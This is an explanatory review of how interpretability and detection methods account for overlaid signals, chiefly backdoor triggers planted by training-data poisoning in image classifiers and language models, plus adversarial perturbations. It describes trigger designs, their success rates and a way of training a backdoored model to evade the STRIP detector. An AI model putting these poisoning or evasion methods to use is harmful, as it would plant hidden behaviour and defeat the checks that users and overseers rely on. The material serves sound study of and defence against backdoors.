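# Can interpretability methods explain how an overlaid signal changes a neural network's decision?

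## What overlaid signals are and what explaining them would require

An overlaid signal is a pattern that someone adds to an input's original content, such as a sticker on a photographed road sign, a faint wave across a whole image or a stray phrase in the middle of a text. The image or text that carries the signal is the host input. A neural network may classify a host correctly but give a different answer once the signal is added, even though a person can still easily see what the host shows. Interpretability research tries to explain why a network gave its output. Overlaid signals are a good test of interpretability methods because the experimenter knows exactly what changed in the input.

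Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, set up a simple case with German traffic signs. They took a small image classifier with 16 sign classes and chose one of them, the speed limit of 50, as the target class, meaning the output that the signal should produce. To a fifth of the training images of that class they added a wave:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

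Here i and j are the row and column of a pixel, m is the width of the image in pixels, f is the number of cycles across the image and Δ is the amplitude. The value does not depend on the row, so the wave appears as soft vertical stripes. In training, the wave had six cycles across an image 32 pixels wide and an amplitude of 20 on a brightness scale that runs to 255. Every striped training image showed a 50 sign and kept its correct label. After training, the network still classified more than 95% of unmarked signs correctly in every class. When the researchers added the wave to other signs at an amplitude of 30, the network classified many of them as 50 signs.

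The wave had become a trigger, an overlaid signal that training has linked to a chosen response. A backdoored model (some papers say "trojaned") is a network that behaves normally except when its trigger is present.

The usual measure of a trigger is its attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying it that receive the target output. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write it as the probability that f(T(x)) equals the target class, where T applies the trigger to a test image x and f is the network. If x ranges over the whole test set, images that already belong to the target class count as successes. With ten equally common classes, a network that ignored the trigger would then score about 10%. Barni and colleagues excluded images that already belonged to the target class.

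The paper's most detailed figures come from handwritten digits rather than signs. Digits sit on a dark, nearly uniform background, so a ramp, a brightness that rises evenly from left to right, was enough without using the wave. The table shows the share of other digits that the network read as a 4 when the ramp was added to them. The ramp's strength in training was always 30.

| Share of training 4s with the ramp | Test strength 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
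|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 34% | 44% |
| 30% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 40% | 69% | 77% | 88% | 92% |

With 30% of the 4s marked, the success rate rises gradually from 67% to 90% as the ramp gets stronger. Each image could still have a sharp threshold, because the success rate only counts how many images flip. The figures do show that the host image matters. The ramp is identical on every digit, so if a strength of 30 flips two thirds of them and not the rest, the difference must lie in the digits. Similarly, with the 50 sign as target, other speed-limit signs were generally easier to flip than signs of other kinds.

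Barni and colleagues remark that the signal should be a sufficient condition for the target class but not a necessary one, though "sufficient" overstates the effect of a signal that fails on a third of the images it is added to. If too few training 4s carry the ramp, the network learns nothing about it. If too many do, it learns the ramp instead of the shape and fails on ordinary 4s. In between, either the shape or the ramp can lead to the output "4", so an explanation of that output has to establish which one did.

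Leaving the labels unchanged also affects how much the network relies on the signal. In the more common design, the experimenter relabels the marked images, so two nearly identical stop signs carry different labels and the network has to use the signal to tell them apart. When the labels stay true, the shape already determines the class, and Barni and colleagues needed roughly ten times the share of marked images for the ramp to have any effect. So there is little reason to expect every trigger to have the same relation to its host.

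### Forms of overlay

Write x for the host and x′ for the input that carries the signal. A patch replaces part of the host:

x′ = (1 − M)x + Md

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, d is the pattern, and the mask M is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere. A patch, the standard localized signal, replaces the host pixels beneath it and leaves the others unchanged. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used patches such as a small "x" in the corner of a digit image and a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, which their network then classified as a speed-limit sign.

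Barni's wave and ramp are additions, x′ = x + v. They are diffuse signals: they touch nearly every pixel and erase none, and anyone who knows v can subtract it and get the host back (apart from pixels that hit the limits of the brightness scale). Blending looks similar but is not the same thing:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a Hello Kitty cartoon k into photographs of faces this way and found that the attack's success rate rose steadily with the blend ratio α. This is again a graded response, but it is harder to interpret, because a larger α both strengthens the cartoon and fades the face, and either change could have raised the success rate. For patches, the closest equivalent to α is size. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained more than 11,000 backdoored image classifiers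 and found that trigger size influenced success more than the share of marked training images did.

Some overlays have no fixed pattern. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, warped each image slightly, x′ = W(x, F), where F is a fixed field of small displacements that sets where each pixel takes its value from. The field is the same for every image, but the resulting change depends on the image. Edges shift, while an even patch of sky looks the same as before. In their test, people mistook 38.6% of the warped images for untouched ones, against 2.7% of images with stripes like Barni's. They also found that a network can learn a different trigger from the one the experimenter designed, so a planted trigger may not be reliable ground truth. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned pixel-level artifacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, and preventing this required extra training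 images with random warps and correct labels.

In an earlier design, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), the signal's effect depends almost entirely on its host. A second network computes a new pattern for each image. The pattern succeeded more than 99% of the time on its own image. When it was placed on a different image, the classifier still gave the right answer 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset. Nguyen and Tran trained the classifier to behave this way, so the result is weak evidence about how networks behave by default, but it shows that a network can respond to the match between signal and host rather than to the signal alone.

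Text works differently because a language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is either present or absent, so a phrase can't be inserted at 20% strength. Early experiments inserted a single odd token such as "cf", according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). The triggers in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also include a biblical or Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. Like a warp, these can't be isolated as a separate piece of the input.

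A cleaner example comes from *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French language models whose developers deliberately planted harmless triggers during the initial training. In the model with 8 billion parameters, a sequence of three Latin words switches the output from English to French 98.9% of the time. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested the five other orders of those words. Four still worked at least 96% of the time, while the fifth, a full reversal, worked 69.8% of the time, so text can carry a kind of partial signal. The training samples printed in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also show that the trigger changes only the language, while the host still determines what the text is about. In one sample, an English list of institutions breaks off at the trigger and continues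 in French with schools, community technology centers and libraries.

### Planted triggers and signals outside training

All of these signals are planted, meaning that someone put them into the training data and attached a response to them. Networks also change their answers for signals that were never in training. The best-known are adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker computes against a finished network. Gu and colleagues distinguish such inputs, which they call bugs in honestly trained models, from backdoors, which an attacker introduces.

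For interpretability, planted triggers and unplanned signals differ mainly in what the experimenter knows. With a planted trigger, the experimenter knows the pattern and the target class, and often has a twin network trained without the trigger for comparison. Even these don't fully establish what the correct explanation is, as the artifacts in the warping experiment show. With an unplanned signal, the change in the output may be the only thing to check an explanation against. Most of the firm evidence therefore comes from planted triggers, and whether it carries over to unplanned signals is an open question.

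### Inside the network

Gu and colleagues illustrate how a backdoor could work with two networks side by side. One classifies the image, the other only detects the trigger, and a final layer overrides the classification whenever the detector fires. In a real backdoored model, training has to fit both jobs into the weights of a single network, and researchers have to examine that network to find out whether anything like a separate detector forms.

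Interpretability methods examine activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the previous layer for a given input. The last layer produces logits, one raw score per class or possible next token, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. A classifier's decision is the class with the highest logit. A signal can therefore flip a decision by raising the logit of the target class, lowering that of the host's true class, or both, and the success rate does not distinguish between these cases.

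Barni's classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Most recent work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models. A transformer for images cuts the picture into square tiles and handles each as a token, and it usually adds one extra token that collects information for the final classification. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

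h′ = h + A(h) + F(h + A(h))

where h is the stream before the layer and h′ the stream after it. A is attention, the only part that moves information between tokens. F is a small network that works on each token separately. Because everything enters by addition, researchers can split a logit into contributions from the individual parts. It does not follow that signal and host contribute separately. What A and F add depends in a nonlinear way on all that is already in the stream, and by the middle layers that is a mixture of both.

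Attention consists of several heads, each with weights that measure how much information one token draws from every other. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, shows a head in a backdoored text classifier that puts its weight on the word "brilliant" in an ordinary sentence. When the trigger word "entirely" is inserted, the weight moves to it. This is suggestive, but the weights only show where a head draws information from, and the rest of the network might not use that information. Testing for a cause requires changing something inside the network and observing the output, and there are three main ways to do this.

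Ablation tests whether a network's output depends on a component by removing that component's contribution. To do this, researchers replace the component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews evidence that the result depends on this choice, which papers often don't state.

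Patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. (It has nothing to do with patches on images, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing and interchange intervention among its other names.) The worked example in *PatchLens* (2026) uses two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first and stores its activations, runs the second, then runs the second again with one stored activation in place of its own. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that activation carried information that separates the two. An overlaid signal supplies an almost ideal pair, the same host with and without it. For the Latin trigger Kulumba and colleagues score each component by

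recovery = 100 × (patched − without) / (with − without)

where each term is the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words, taken in the patched run, the run with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise, and the run with the trigger intact. If the trigger moves this difference from −4 to 8 and patching one component moves it from −4 to 2, the recovery is 50%. Readers of this literature should watch the word "clean": for Kulumba and colleagues the clean run is the one with the working trigger, while in most writing on backdoors a clean input is one without it.

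Steering adds a direction, a vector that represents one feature, to a network's activations. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) obtain a direction for the trigger by averaging the differences between the activations of many images with and without it. They then add this direction to images without the trigger, to see whether the target class appears, and subtract it from images with the trigger. Averaging keeps the effects that the trigger has on every host image but cancels much of what it does only on some, which is where one would look for interactions between the trigger and the host image.

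Patching part of an activation can change a network's output through a normally dormant pathway, according to work cited in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. A successful intervention can therefore mislead experimenters about how the network normally produces the behavior.

### Three questions

To explain a decision that an overlaid signal has changed, one has to answer three questions, and they get harder as they go.

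An attribution method scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. If the signal is a sticker, the mask M marks its location, and researchers can check the scores against M. Barni's wave covers the whole image, so its location explains nothing. A useful explanation would give the wave's frequency, six cycles across the width of the image, which a heatmap of scores can't express.

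A signal may combine with its host by replacing the host's evidence, adding to it, or changing how the network processes it. The interaction is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects, and measuring it requires varying the signal and host independently. The digit experiment varied the strength of the ramp but averaged over the hosts, so it shows that the host matters but not how.

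Explaining an overlaid signal requires identifying the internal steps by which it changes the output. Kulumba and colleagues divide this process into detecting the trigger, carrying the result through the middle layers and redirecting the output at the end. Measuring outputs cannot show how a network does any of this. For example, success rates could be identical whether the ramp activates the same internal features as a genuine 4 or follows a separate path that meets them only at the logits.

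## Whether the signal overrides the host input or combines with it

The outputs of a network can show how much the host still matters once the signal is there. To find out, an experimenter runs the network on four inputs and records the target logit g each time: the host with the signal, the host alone, the signal alone, and an input with neither. The interaction is

I = g(both) − g(host only) − g(signal only) + g(neither)

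If I is zero, the effects of signal and host simply add up.

The catch is that a network can't take an empty input. When the host is gone, something has to fill the space around a sticker, such as black pixels, noise or another photograph. Call this filler the background, and the formula becomes

I = [g(signal on host) − g(host)] − [g(signal on background) − g]

The interaction score is the signal's effect on the host minus its effect on the background, so the "neither" input, which contains only the background, acts as a second host. If the signal has no effect on the chosen background, its whole effect on the host counts as interaction. If the background closely resembles the host, the interaction is near zero however the network works. An interaction score therefore means very little unless the background is stated.

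### Override, addition and gating

To illustrate how a signal could relate to its host, suppose the target logit is 0 for the background, 4 for host A and −4 for host B, and the signal raises it to 10 on the background.

| How the signal works | A with signal | B with signal | Interaction on A | Interaction on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Override | 10 | 10 | −4 | +4 |
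| Gating (works on A only) | 14 | −4 | 0 | −10 |

Under addition, the signal raises the logit by the same amount on every host. Under an override, the logit ends up at the same value on every host, so the interaction exactly cancels the host's contribution. Under gating, the signal works only on certain hosts. Addition and gating give the same result on host A, so an experimenter has to test several hosts to tell them apart. The gating row also depends on the background. If the signal had no effect on the background, the interaction would be 10 on A and 0 on B.

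Attack success rates are a poor guide to whether a signal overrides the host input or combines with it. Suppose a signal adds 6 to the target logit on every host. It will flip a host whose own class leads the target by 4, but not one whose class leads by 8. Addition could therefore explain why the ramp that Barni and colleagues used flipped only some digits. A success rate near 100% doesn't prove an override either, since a large enough addition would flip every host.

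Gating is easier to see. In *STRIP* (2019), Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs with a trigger meant to make it label images from seven classes, including cats and airplanes, as horses. The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They note that it would have worked on every class if the training data had not included marked images from the other classes with correct labels. That suggests a network learns the host-independent rule by default. Gating can also occur without a planted trigger. In *CD-UAP* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed a single perturbation that causes an already trained network to make errors only on a chosen group of classes.

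One kind of trigger fits none of these patterns because it changes what the network does with the host input, while the host still determines the answer. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) includes a network that classifies every marked digit as the next one up, so that a 3 becomes a 4. The Latin trigger in the Gaperon models, which switches only the language, is similar.

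### Correlating the logits

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) examines all the logits instead of only the target's. It studies universal adversarial perturbations, faint patterns that each change a trained network's answer on most images. The perturbations in the study altered each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255.

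They fed the network an image a, a pattern b and the sum c = a + b. This gave three lists of logits, La, Lb and Lc, with one number per class. They computed the Pearson correlation of La with Lc and of Lb with Lc. The coefficient is 1 if two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. The input whose logits have the higher correlation with Lc counts as dominant.

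As a check, 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs were added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time it was the photograph with the higher correlation. In the other 555, the network gave the sum a label it had given to neither photograph. So adding two natural images produces a new label more often than not, and an overlay that reliably determines the label is unusual.

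The next table gives individual cases for one convolutional network, VGG19, from the *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples* (2020).

| Photograph | What the researchers added | Correlation of sum with photograph | Correlation of sum with addition | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorikeet | Random noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | lorikeet |
| Lorikeet | Universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" | 0.06 | 0.95 | sea lion |
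| Lorikeet | Universal perturbation with no chosen target | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier |
| Lorikeet | Perturbation computed for this photograph only | 0.95 | −0.01 | macaw |
| Pineapple | Universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" | 0.85 | 0.28 | pineapple |

The bird photograph in the second row has about as little in common with the result as random noise does in the first row. Zhang and colleagues concluded from cases like this that universal perturbations are themselves features and that images behave "like noise" to them.

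Some of their own results support this. Photographs from unrelated collections worked almost as well for computing perturbations as the network's own training images, so the particular content of the hosts evidently mattered little. But when they used actual noise instead of photographs, the perturbations reached the target class on 0.0% of images on all five networks they tried. The comparison with noise therefore goes too far, since noise can't replace photographs in computing the perturbation.

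The pineapple is also a problem for the view that the host is only background. Averaged over eight target classes, the perturbations reached their target on between 49% of images (for the weakest of the five networks) and 75% (for the strongest). The host therefore matters, since it prevented the signal from succeeding in a quarter to a half of all cases. Zhang and colleagues themselves explain the pineapple by saying that some images have more dominant features than others.

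A high correlation shows that the sum's logits resemble those of the perturbation, which can happen with or without an override. Suppose the logits simply add, Lc = La + Lb, where La and Lb are uncorrelated and the logits in Lb have four times the standard deviation of those in La. Lc then has a correlation of 0.97 with Lb and 0.24 with La. These values are nearly the same as those in the noise row, even though a has made its full contribution to every logit.

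The coefficient also ignores scale, which matters in the lorikeet example. The plotted logits reach around 20 for the photograph and around 50 for the sea lion perturbation alone, but around 150 for the two together, where addition would give about 70. The perturbation seems to have a much larger effect on a photograph than on a nearly blank input, which is a strong positive interaction that the coefficient of 0.95 doesn't measure. The opposite also occurs. Perturbations that Zhang and colleagues computed on plain white images gave "sea lion" as the top logit when they were the only input, but when they were combined with real images, the network classified only 0.1% to 0.7% as sea lions.

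If La and Lb are uncorrelated, and Zhang and colleagues say they nearly are, the squares of the two correlations with Lc add up to the share of the variation in Lc that a weighted sum of La and Lb could reproduce. That share is 91% for the lorikeet with the sea lion perturbation. It averages about 56% for the photograph pairs that got a third label, so a large part of the response there comes from the combination.

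The perturbation made for one photograph shows most clearly that high correlation does not imply dominance. The logits of the sum still correlate at 0.95 with those of the original photograph, but the network classifies the sum as "macaw". A decision depends on the top one or two logits, which can change places while the rest stay the same.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021) offers a reason why faint patterns can dominate. It reports that each input's influence on the combined output depends on its magnitude and even more on its spatial frequency, meaning how finely its brightness varies. The perturbations that work on most images are high-frequency patterns. A planted trigger need not follow this rule.

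### Changing the host under the signal

A more direct test of override is to keep the signal, change the host and see whether the network's answer changes. Gao and colleagues used this idea in STRIP, a detector that checks each input while the network is in use. STRIP superimposes a different clean image on each of several copies of a suspect image, and the network classifies the blends. The answers should agree if a trigger overrides the host, and vary if the suspect image is clean.

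Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how scattered the answers are, where p is the share of answers in each class. With ten overlays, ten identical answers give 0 bits. Ten different answers have a share of 0.1 each and give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Seven answers in one class and one in each of three other classes give 1.36 bits.

Gao and colleagues explain the idea this way, but their formula is a little different. It computes the entropy of the class probabilities that the network assigns to each blend, then averages the result over the blends. If a network were certain about every blend but gave ten different answers, those answers would have an entropy of 3.32 bits, yet the formula would return 0 and STRIP would flag the image. The formula measures how confident the network is, and it detects agreement only because confidence and agreement tend to occur together.

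In STRIP's experiments on one set of small photographs, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029 bits, and the highest among 2,000 marked images was below a hundred-millionth of a bit. The user sets the threshold from clean images alone, by choosing how many false alarms to accept. With a false alarm rate of 1% and 100 overlays, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits that had a small square in the corner. It missed none of the marked images in the other four combinations of dataset and trigger. For traffic signs, ten overlays were enough.

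These results are good evidence that some triggers control the output across a wide range of hosts. They don't show whether a trigger overrides the host's effect or adds a very large one to it, because the output would follow the trigger after blending in either case.

STRIP also depends on the signal surviving the blending. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) points out that blending alters the signal along with the host, and predicts that STRIP fails when the signal overlaps the main content of the image, but this does not always happen. Gao and colleagues spread a 70% transparent Hello Kitty over entire photographs, and STRIP still separated marked from clean images without error. The margin was narrow, with a highest entropy of 0.0024 for marked images and a lowest of 0.0035 for clean ones.

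Fu and colleagues later tested STRIP on fifteen triggers. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random marked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trigger | STRIP's score |
|---|---|
| White box on traffic signs | 0.93 |
| One pixel in the center of a digit | 0.78 |
| Slight warp, small photographs | 0.51 |
| Label shift (each digit becomes the next one up) | 0.46 |
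| Slight warp, traffic signs | 0.42 |
| Photo filter over the whole image | 0.40 |

The low scores have at least two different causes. Fu and colleagues say that blending breaks many triggers. This is plausible for the warps and the filter, since overlaying an ordinary image brings back unwarped edges and unfiltered colors. With the label shift, the predictions would vary even if the trigger survived every blend, because they depend on the host by design. STRIP therefore can't distinguish a signal that is gone from one whose effect depends on the host, since both can produce high entropy on a marked image.

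A trigger that overrides ordinary host images may not override blended ones, because networks can also learn to respond differently to blends. Gao and colleagues trained a backdoored model to give random answers to blends of marked images. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of unblended marked images, but the entropies of marked and clean images now looked alike.

For text, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, replaced 70% of the words in each copy with prominent words from other texts. The trigger in their film reviews was seven words at fixed positions, about two of which would survive on average. At a 3% false alarm rate, the test still missed only 2.05% of marked reviews when the new words came from reviews of the opposite sentiment, and 10.3% when they came from any review. A fragment of the trigger often seems to be enough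 to keep the model's answer the same. The test did less well on a traffic sign classifier that someone else had backdoored with a tiny white square as the trigger, missing 7.3% of marked inputs.

Pasting avoids the fading that comes with blending. Fu and colleagues cut a region out of the suspect image and paste it at the same place into each of 30 clean images. They then compute two shares:

robustness = share of pastes that get the suspect image's answer

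weakness = share of pastes that keep the clean image's answer

Pasting in the other direction, from the clean images into the suspect image, gives two more measures. Sensitivity is the share of the resulting images that the network still classifies as it did the suspect image, and inverse sensitivity is the share that it classifies as it did the clean image used for the paste.

Robustness is high and weakness low if the region contains a trigger that overrides its host, while a region containing nothing important gives low robustness and high weakness. A label-shifting trigger should make both low, because a marked 3 gives "4" while the same trigger on a 7 gives "8". The two shares can therefore separate cases that entropy does not, at least where the cut includes the trigger. Fu and colleagues mostly used regions around the center of the image, in sixteen sizes.

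Diffuse signals such as a warp can't be cut out of their host, so a fifth measure was added for them, the share of answers that stay the same under random noise. Together, the five measures scored at least 0.92 on all fifteen triggers. Without the noise measure, the score for the warp fell to 0.51 on small photographs and 0.75 on traffic signs. The noise measure is a good detector, but it gives little information about how signal and host combine, because noise disturbs both at once.

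### Masking the input step by step

The most recent of these tests removes content instead of adding it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, examine image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector (its embedding) for other systems to use. They divide the picture into 256 tiles and mask three quarters of them one by one in random order, computing a new embedding each time. The embedding of a clean picture usually drifts smoothly, while that of a marked picture hardly moves until the mask covers enough of the trigger to disable it, and then jumps. The detector flags any picture whose embeddings a clustering program sorts into more than one group.

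The method flagged 83% to 97% of marked pictures in five experiments. It also flagged 17% to 28% of clean ones, so sudden jumps also occur without triggers.

Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call attention hijacking. They say the encoder's attention to the benign content is "nearly zero" while the trigger is active and returns when the trigger fails. They support the "nearly zero" figure with attention maps but give no measured share of attention. Two of the encoders are ordinary convolutional networks without attention heads, so for those the claim can't literally be about attention weights.

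The masking results are better evidence because they come from changing the input and measuring the effect. Early masking removes mostly host content and barely changes the embedding of a marked picture. If the signal were simply added to the host input, the embedding should change more, because the host's share of it should shrink at the same rate with or without a trigger. The later jump is harder to interpret when the trigger is a patch. In the experiments with CLIP, a widely used encoder, the patch had the area of about five tiles, so masking one tile could remove a fifth of the signal, and an additive signal would also disappear in large steps.

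The diffuse trigger in the same study avoids this problem because it covered the whole picture, so masking removed signal and host at the same rate. An additive signal should then have faded gradually, but the detector still caught 97 of the 100 marked pictures. This favors a threshold above which the signal determines the decision. Once too little of the signal is left, the host determines it again.

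That threshold apparently depends on the host. In the traffic-sign experiment, which had the lowest detection rate, the detector caught 523 marked pictures and missed 109. The trigger had produced its target class on 90% of the caught pictures but only 49% of the missed ones, so it had failed to override the host in about half of the pictures the detector missed.

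## How attribution methods divide credit between signal and host

To see how attribution methods divide a single output between an overlaid signal and its host, let t be the strength of the signal, from 0 when it is absent to 1 when it is fully present. Let h be the strength of whatever in the host supports the target class, such as the open top of a 9 that looks a little like a 4. Now compare two networks with these target logits:

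g = 2t + 2h

g = 4th

At t = h = 1 both logits are 4, and at t = h = 0 both are 0. In the sum, signal and host each contribute 2 regardless of the other. In the product, neither has any effect alone, so the signal only works on hosts that already contain some evidence for the target. The interaction, as defined in the previous section, is 0 for the sum and 4 for the product. Several of the best-known attribution methods still give the sum and the product identical scores.

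A third function, g = 4 min(1, 2t), causes a different problem. It rises until the signal reaches half strength and then stays at 4. It does not depend on the host, so the signal is the only cause of the logit.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The input gradient, ∂g/∂xᵢ, is the slope of the logit with respect to one part of the input. It gives signal and host a score of 2 each in the sum and 4 each in the product, where ∂g/∂t = 4h. A saliency map usually scales its colors to the highest score, so the maps for the sum and the product look the same.

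For the third function, the gradient at t = 1 is zero. The logit has reached a plateau, so slightly weakening or strengthening the signal doesn't change it, but removing the signal would reduce it to zero. This is called saturation, and triggers could well be prone to it, since experimenters usually train until the trigger works on nearly every input, often leaving it stronger than necessary.

Grad-CAM uses slopes at an inner layer of a convolutional network. Each channel k of the layer is a small grid of activations Aᵏ, with high values where the network has found a certain pattern. Grad-CAM averages the slope over the grid to get a weight for each channel, then adds up the weighted grids:

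wₖ = average over i, j of ∂g/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a final step enlarges the grid to the size of the image. If one channel responds to the signal and another to the host's evidence, the weights are 2 and 2 for the sum and 4 and 4 for the product, as with the plain gradient. If the response saturates after this layer, the map is blank.

The grid is also coarse. In a common design, a photograph 224 pixels wide becomes a grid 7 cells wide, so a small sticker shares its cell with host content. If the signal is a wave across the whole image, a channel that responds to it would be active everywhere, and the map would cover the host too. *AntidoteRT* (2022), a defense that uses a variant of Grad-CAM, isolates the trigger's pixels by comparing maps of marked images with maps of correctly classified ones.

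### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the slope along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of content (often a black image), and ends at the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂g(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

For the third function, the slope is 8 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the signal correctly gets 4 and the host 0. For the product, t and h both equal α along the path, so the slope with respect to t is 4α. This averages 2, so the signal gets 2, and the host gets 2 by the same calculation. These are the same scores as for the sum.

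Shapley values come from game theory. They treat the parts of an input as players who join one after another, and credit each part with the change in output when it joins, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_T [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T)] / (n · C(n − 1, |T|))

Here n is the number of parts, T runs over all subsets of the other parts, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of those subsets that are the same size as T. In the product, whichever of the signal and host joins first adds 0 and the other then adds 4, so each again averages 2 over the two orders.

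Both methods satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Since the total is fixed at 4, both methods must include the interaction in the scores of the individual parts. With two parts, the Shapley value of the signal is its effect alone plus half the interaction. A score of 2 can therefore mean that the signal has an effect of 2 alone and no interaction with the host, or that it has no effect alone and an interaction of 4.

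Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because t and h enter the product in the same way. They disagree on the function 4t²h. It equals 4th whenever each strength is 0 or 1, so the Shapley values for the signal and host are still 2 each. Integrated gradients also depend on the function's values at intermediate strengths, and they give the signal 8/3 and the host 4/3.

The result is also odd when the signal overrides the host. Suppose the target logit is 0 for the background, −4 for the host alone, and 10 for the signal with or without the host. The Shapley values are 12 for the signal and −2 for the host. The host gets a negative score even though removing it changes nothing when the signal is present.

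### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion covers one part of the input and measures how far the logit falls. Covering either the signal or the host lowers the logit by 2 in the sum and by the full 4 in the product. Occlusion therefore distinguishes the two functions, but its scores for the product add up to 8, twice the logit.

With two parts, this excess is useful because it equals the interaction. The occlusion scores always add up to the total change plus the interaction (here 4 + 4). With thousands of pixels, the excess mixes the interactions of many groups of pixels, so we can't recover any single interaction from it.

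Occlusion also has trouble with saturation. If a signal has two halves with strengths t₁ and t₂, each at least 1, and the logit is 4 min(1, t₁ + t₂), then covering either half leaves the logit at 4. Both halves score 0, and the map is empty where the signal is. Huang and colleagues' masking experiments suggest that this happens in practice, since the embedding of a marked picture hardly moved until the mask had covered enough of the trigger. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) points out the same weakness for medical notes, where deleting one of two clinical signs changes little if each suffices for an urgent classification.

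LIME covers many random combinations of parts and fits a linear formula to the results. It chooses a constant c and a score aᵢ for each part to minimize

Σₘ π(m) [g(m) − c − Σᵢ aᵢmᵢ]²

where mᵢ is 1 if part i is visible and 0 if it is covered, and the weight π(m) is larger for combinations that keep more of the original. (LIME usually also adds a penalty that shrinks the scores.) For the product, the four combinations of signal and host give 4, 0, 0 and 0, which no linear formula can reproduce. With equal weights the best fit is −1 + 2t + 2h, so the scores are 2 and 2. As the weights concentrate on combinations close to the original, the scores approach 4 and 4, the same as occlusion. The attribution then depends on a setting of the method as much as on the network.

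The formula's fit is more informative than the scores. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the formula reproduces. With equal weights, R² is 1 for the sum and 2/3 for the product, so a poor fit suggests that parts interact. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, uses the same kind of regression, with weights chosen so that the scores are Shapley values.

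| Method | 2t + 2h (signal, host) | 4th (signal, host) | 4 min(1, 2t) (signal, host) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Shapley values | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Occlusion | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 0 |
| LIME | 2, 2 | between 2 and 4 each | 4, 0 |

This difference can affect the network's decision. Suppose a rival class has a logit of 1. Removing the signal lowers the target logit to 2 in the sum, so the network still chooses the target, but to 0 in the product, so it chooses the rival. The signal's Shapley value is 2 in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the signal changed the decision.

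### Choices that change the map

All of these scores treat signal and host as separate parts, which they nearly are when the signal is a sticker. With an added wave, every pixel contains some of both. If xᵢ is the host's brightness and vᵢ the wave's, integrated gradients from a black baseline give the pixel a score of (xᵢ + vᵢ) times the output's average slope with respect to that pixel. The heatmap shows only this combined score, but someone who knows the wave can split it into an xᵢ term and a vᵢ term, then sum each over the image to get one score for the host and one for the signal.

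*MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) offers a way around this problem when the wave is unknown. It applies integrated gradients to the outputs of intermediate layers as well as to the pixels, and finds that this helps to detect smooth patterns and photo filters. That makes sense if the network has gathered a diffuse signal into a few internal features. However, the scores for those layers no longer refer to places in the image.

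The baseline matters at least as much as the method. The factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) means that any pixel equal to its baseline value gets zero, so a black sticker gets no credit with a black baseline, however strongly the network responds to it. When the signal is known, the natural baseline is the same host without it. Integrated gradients then give the signal 2 in the sum and 4 in the product, and the host 0 in both. This correctly measures the effect of adding the signal to this host, but the host would score 0 for any network, because it doesn't change along the path.

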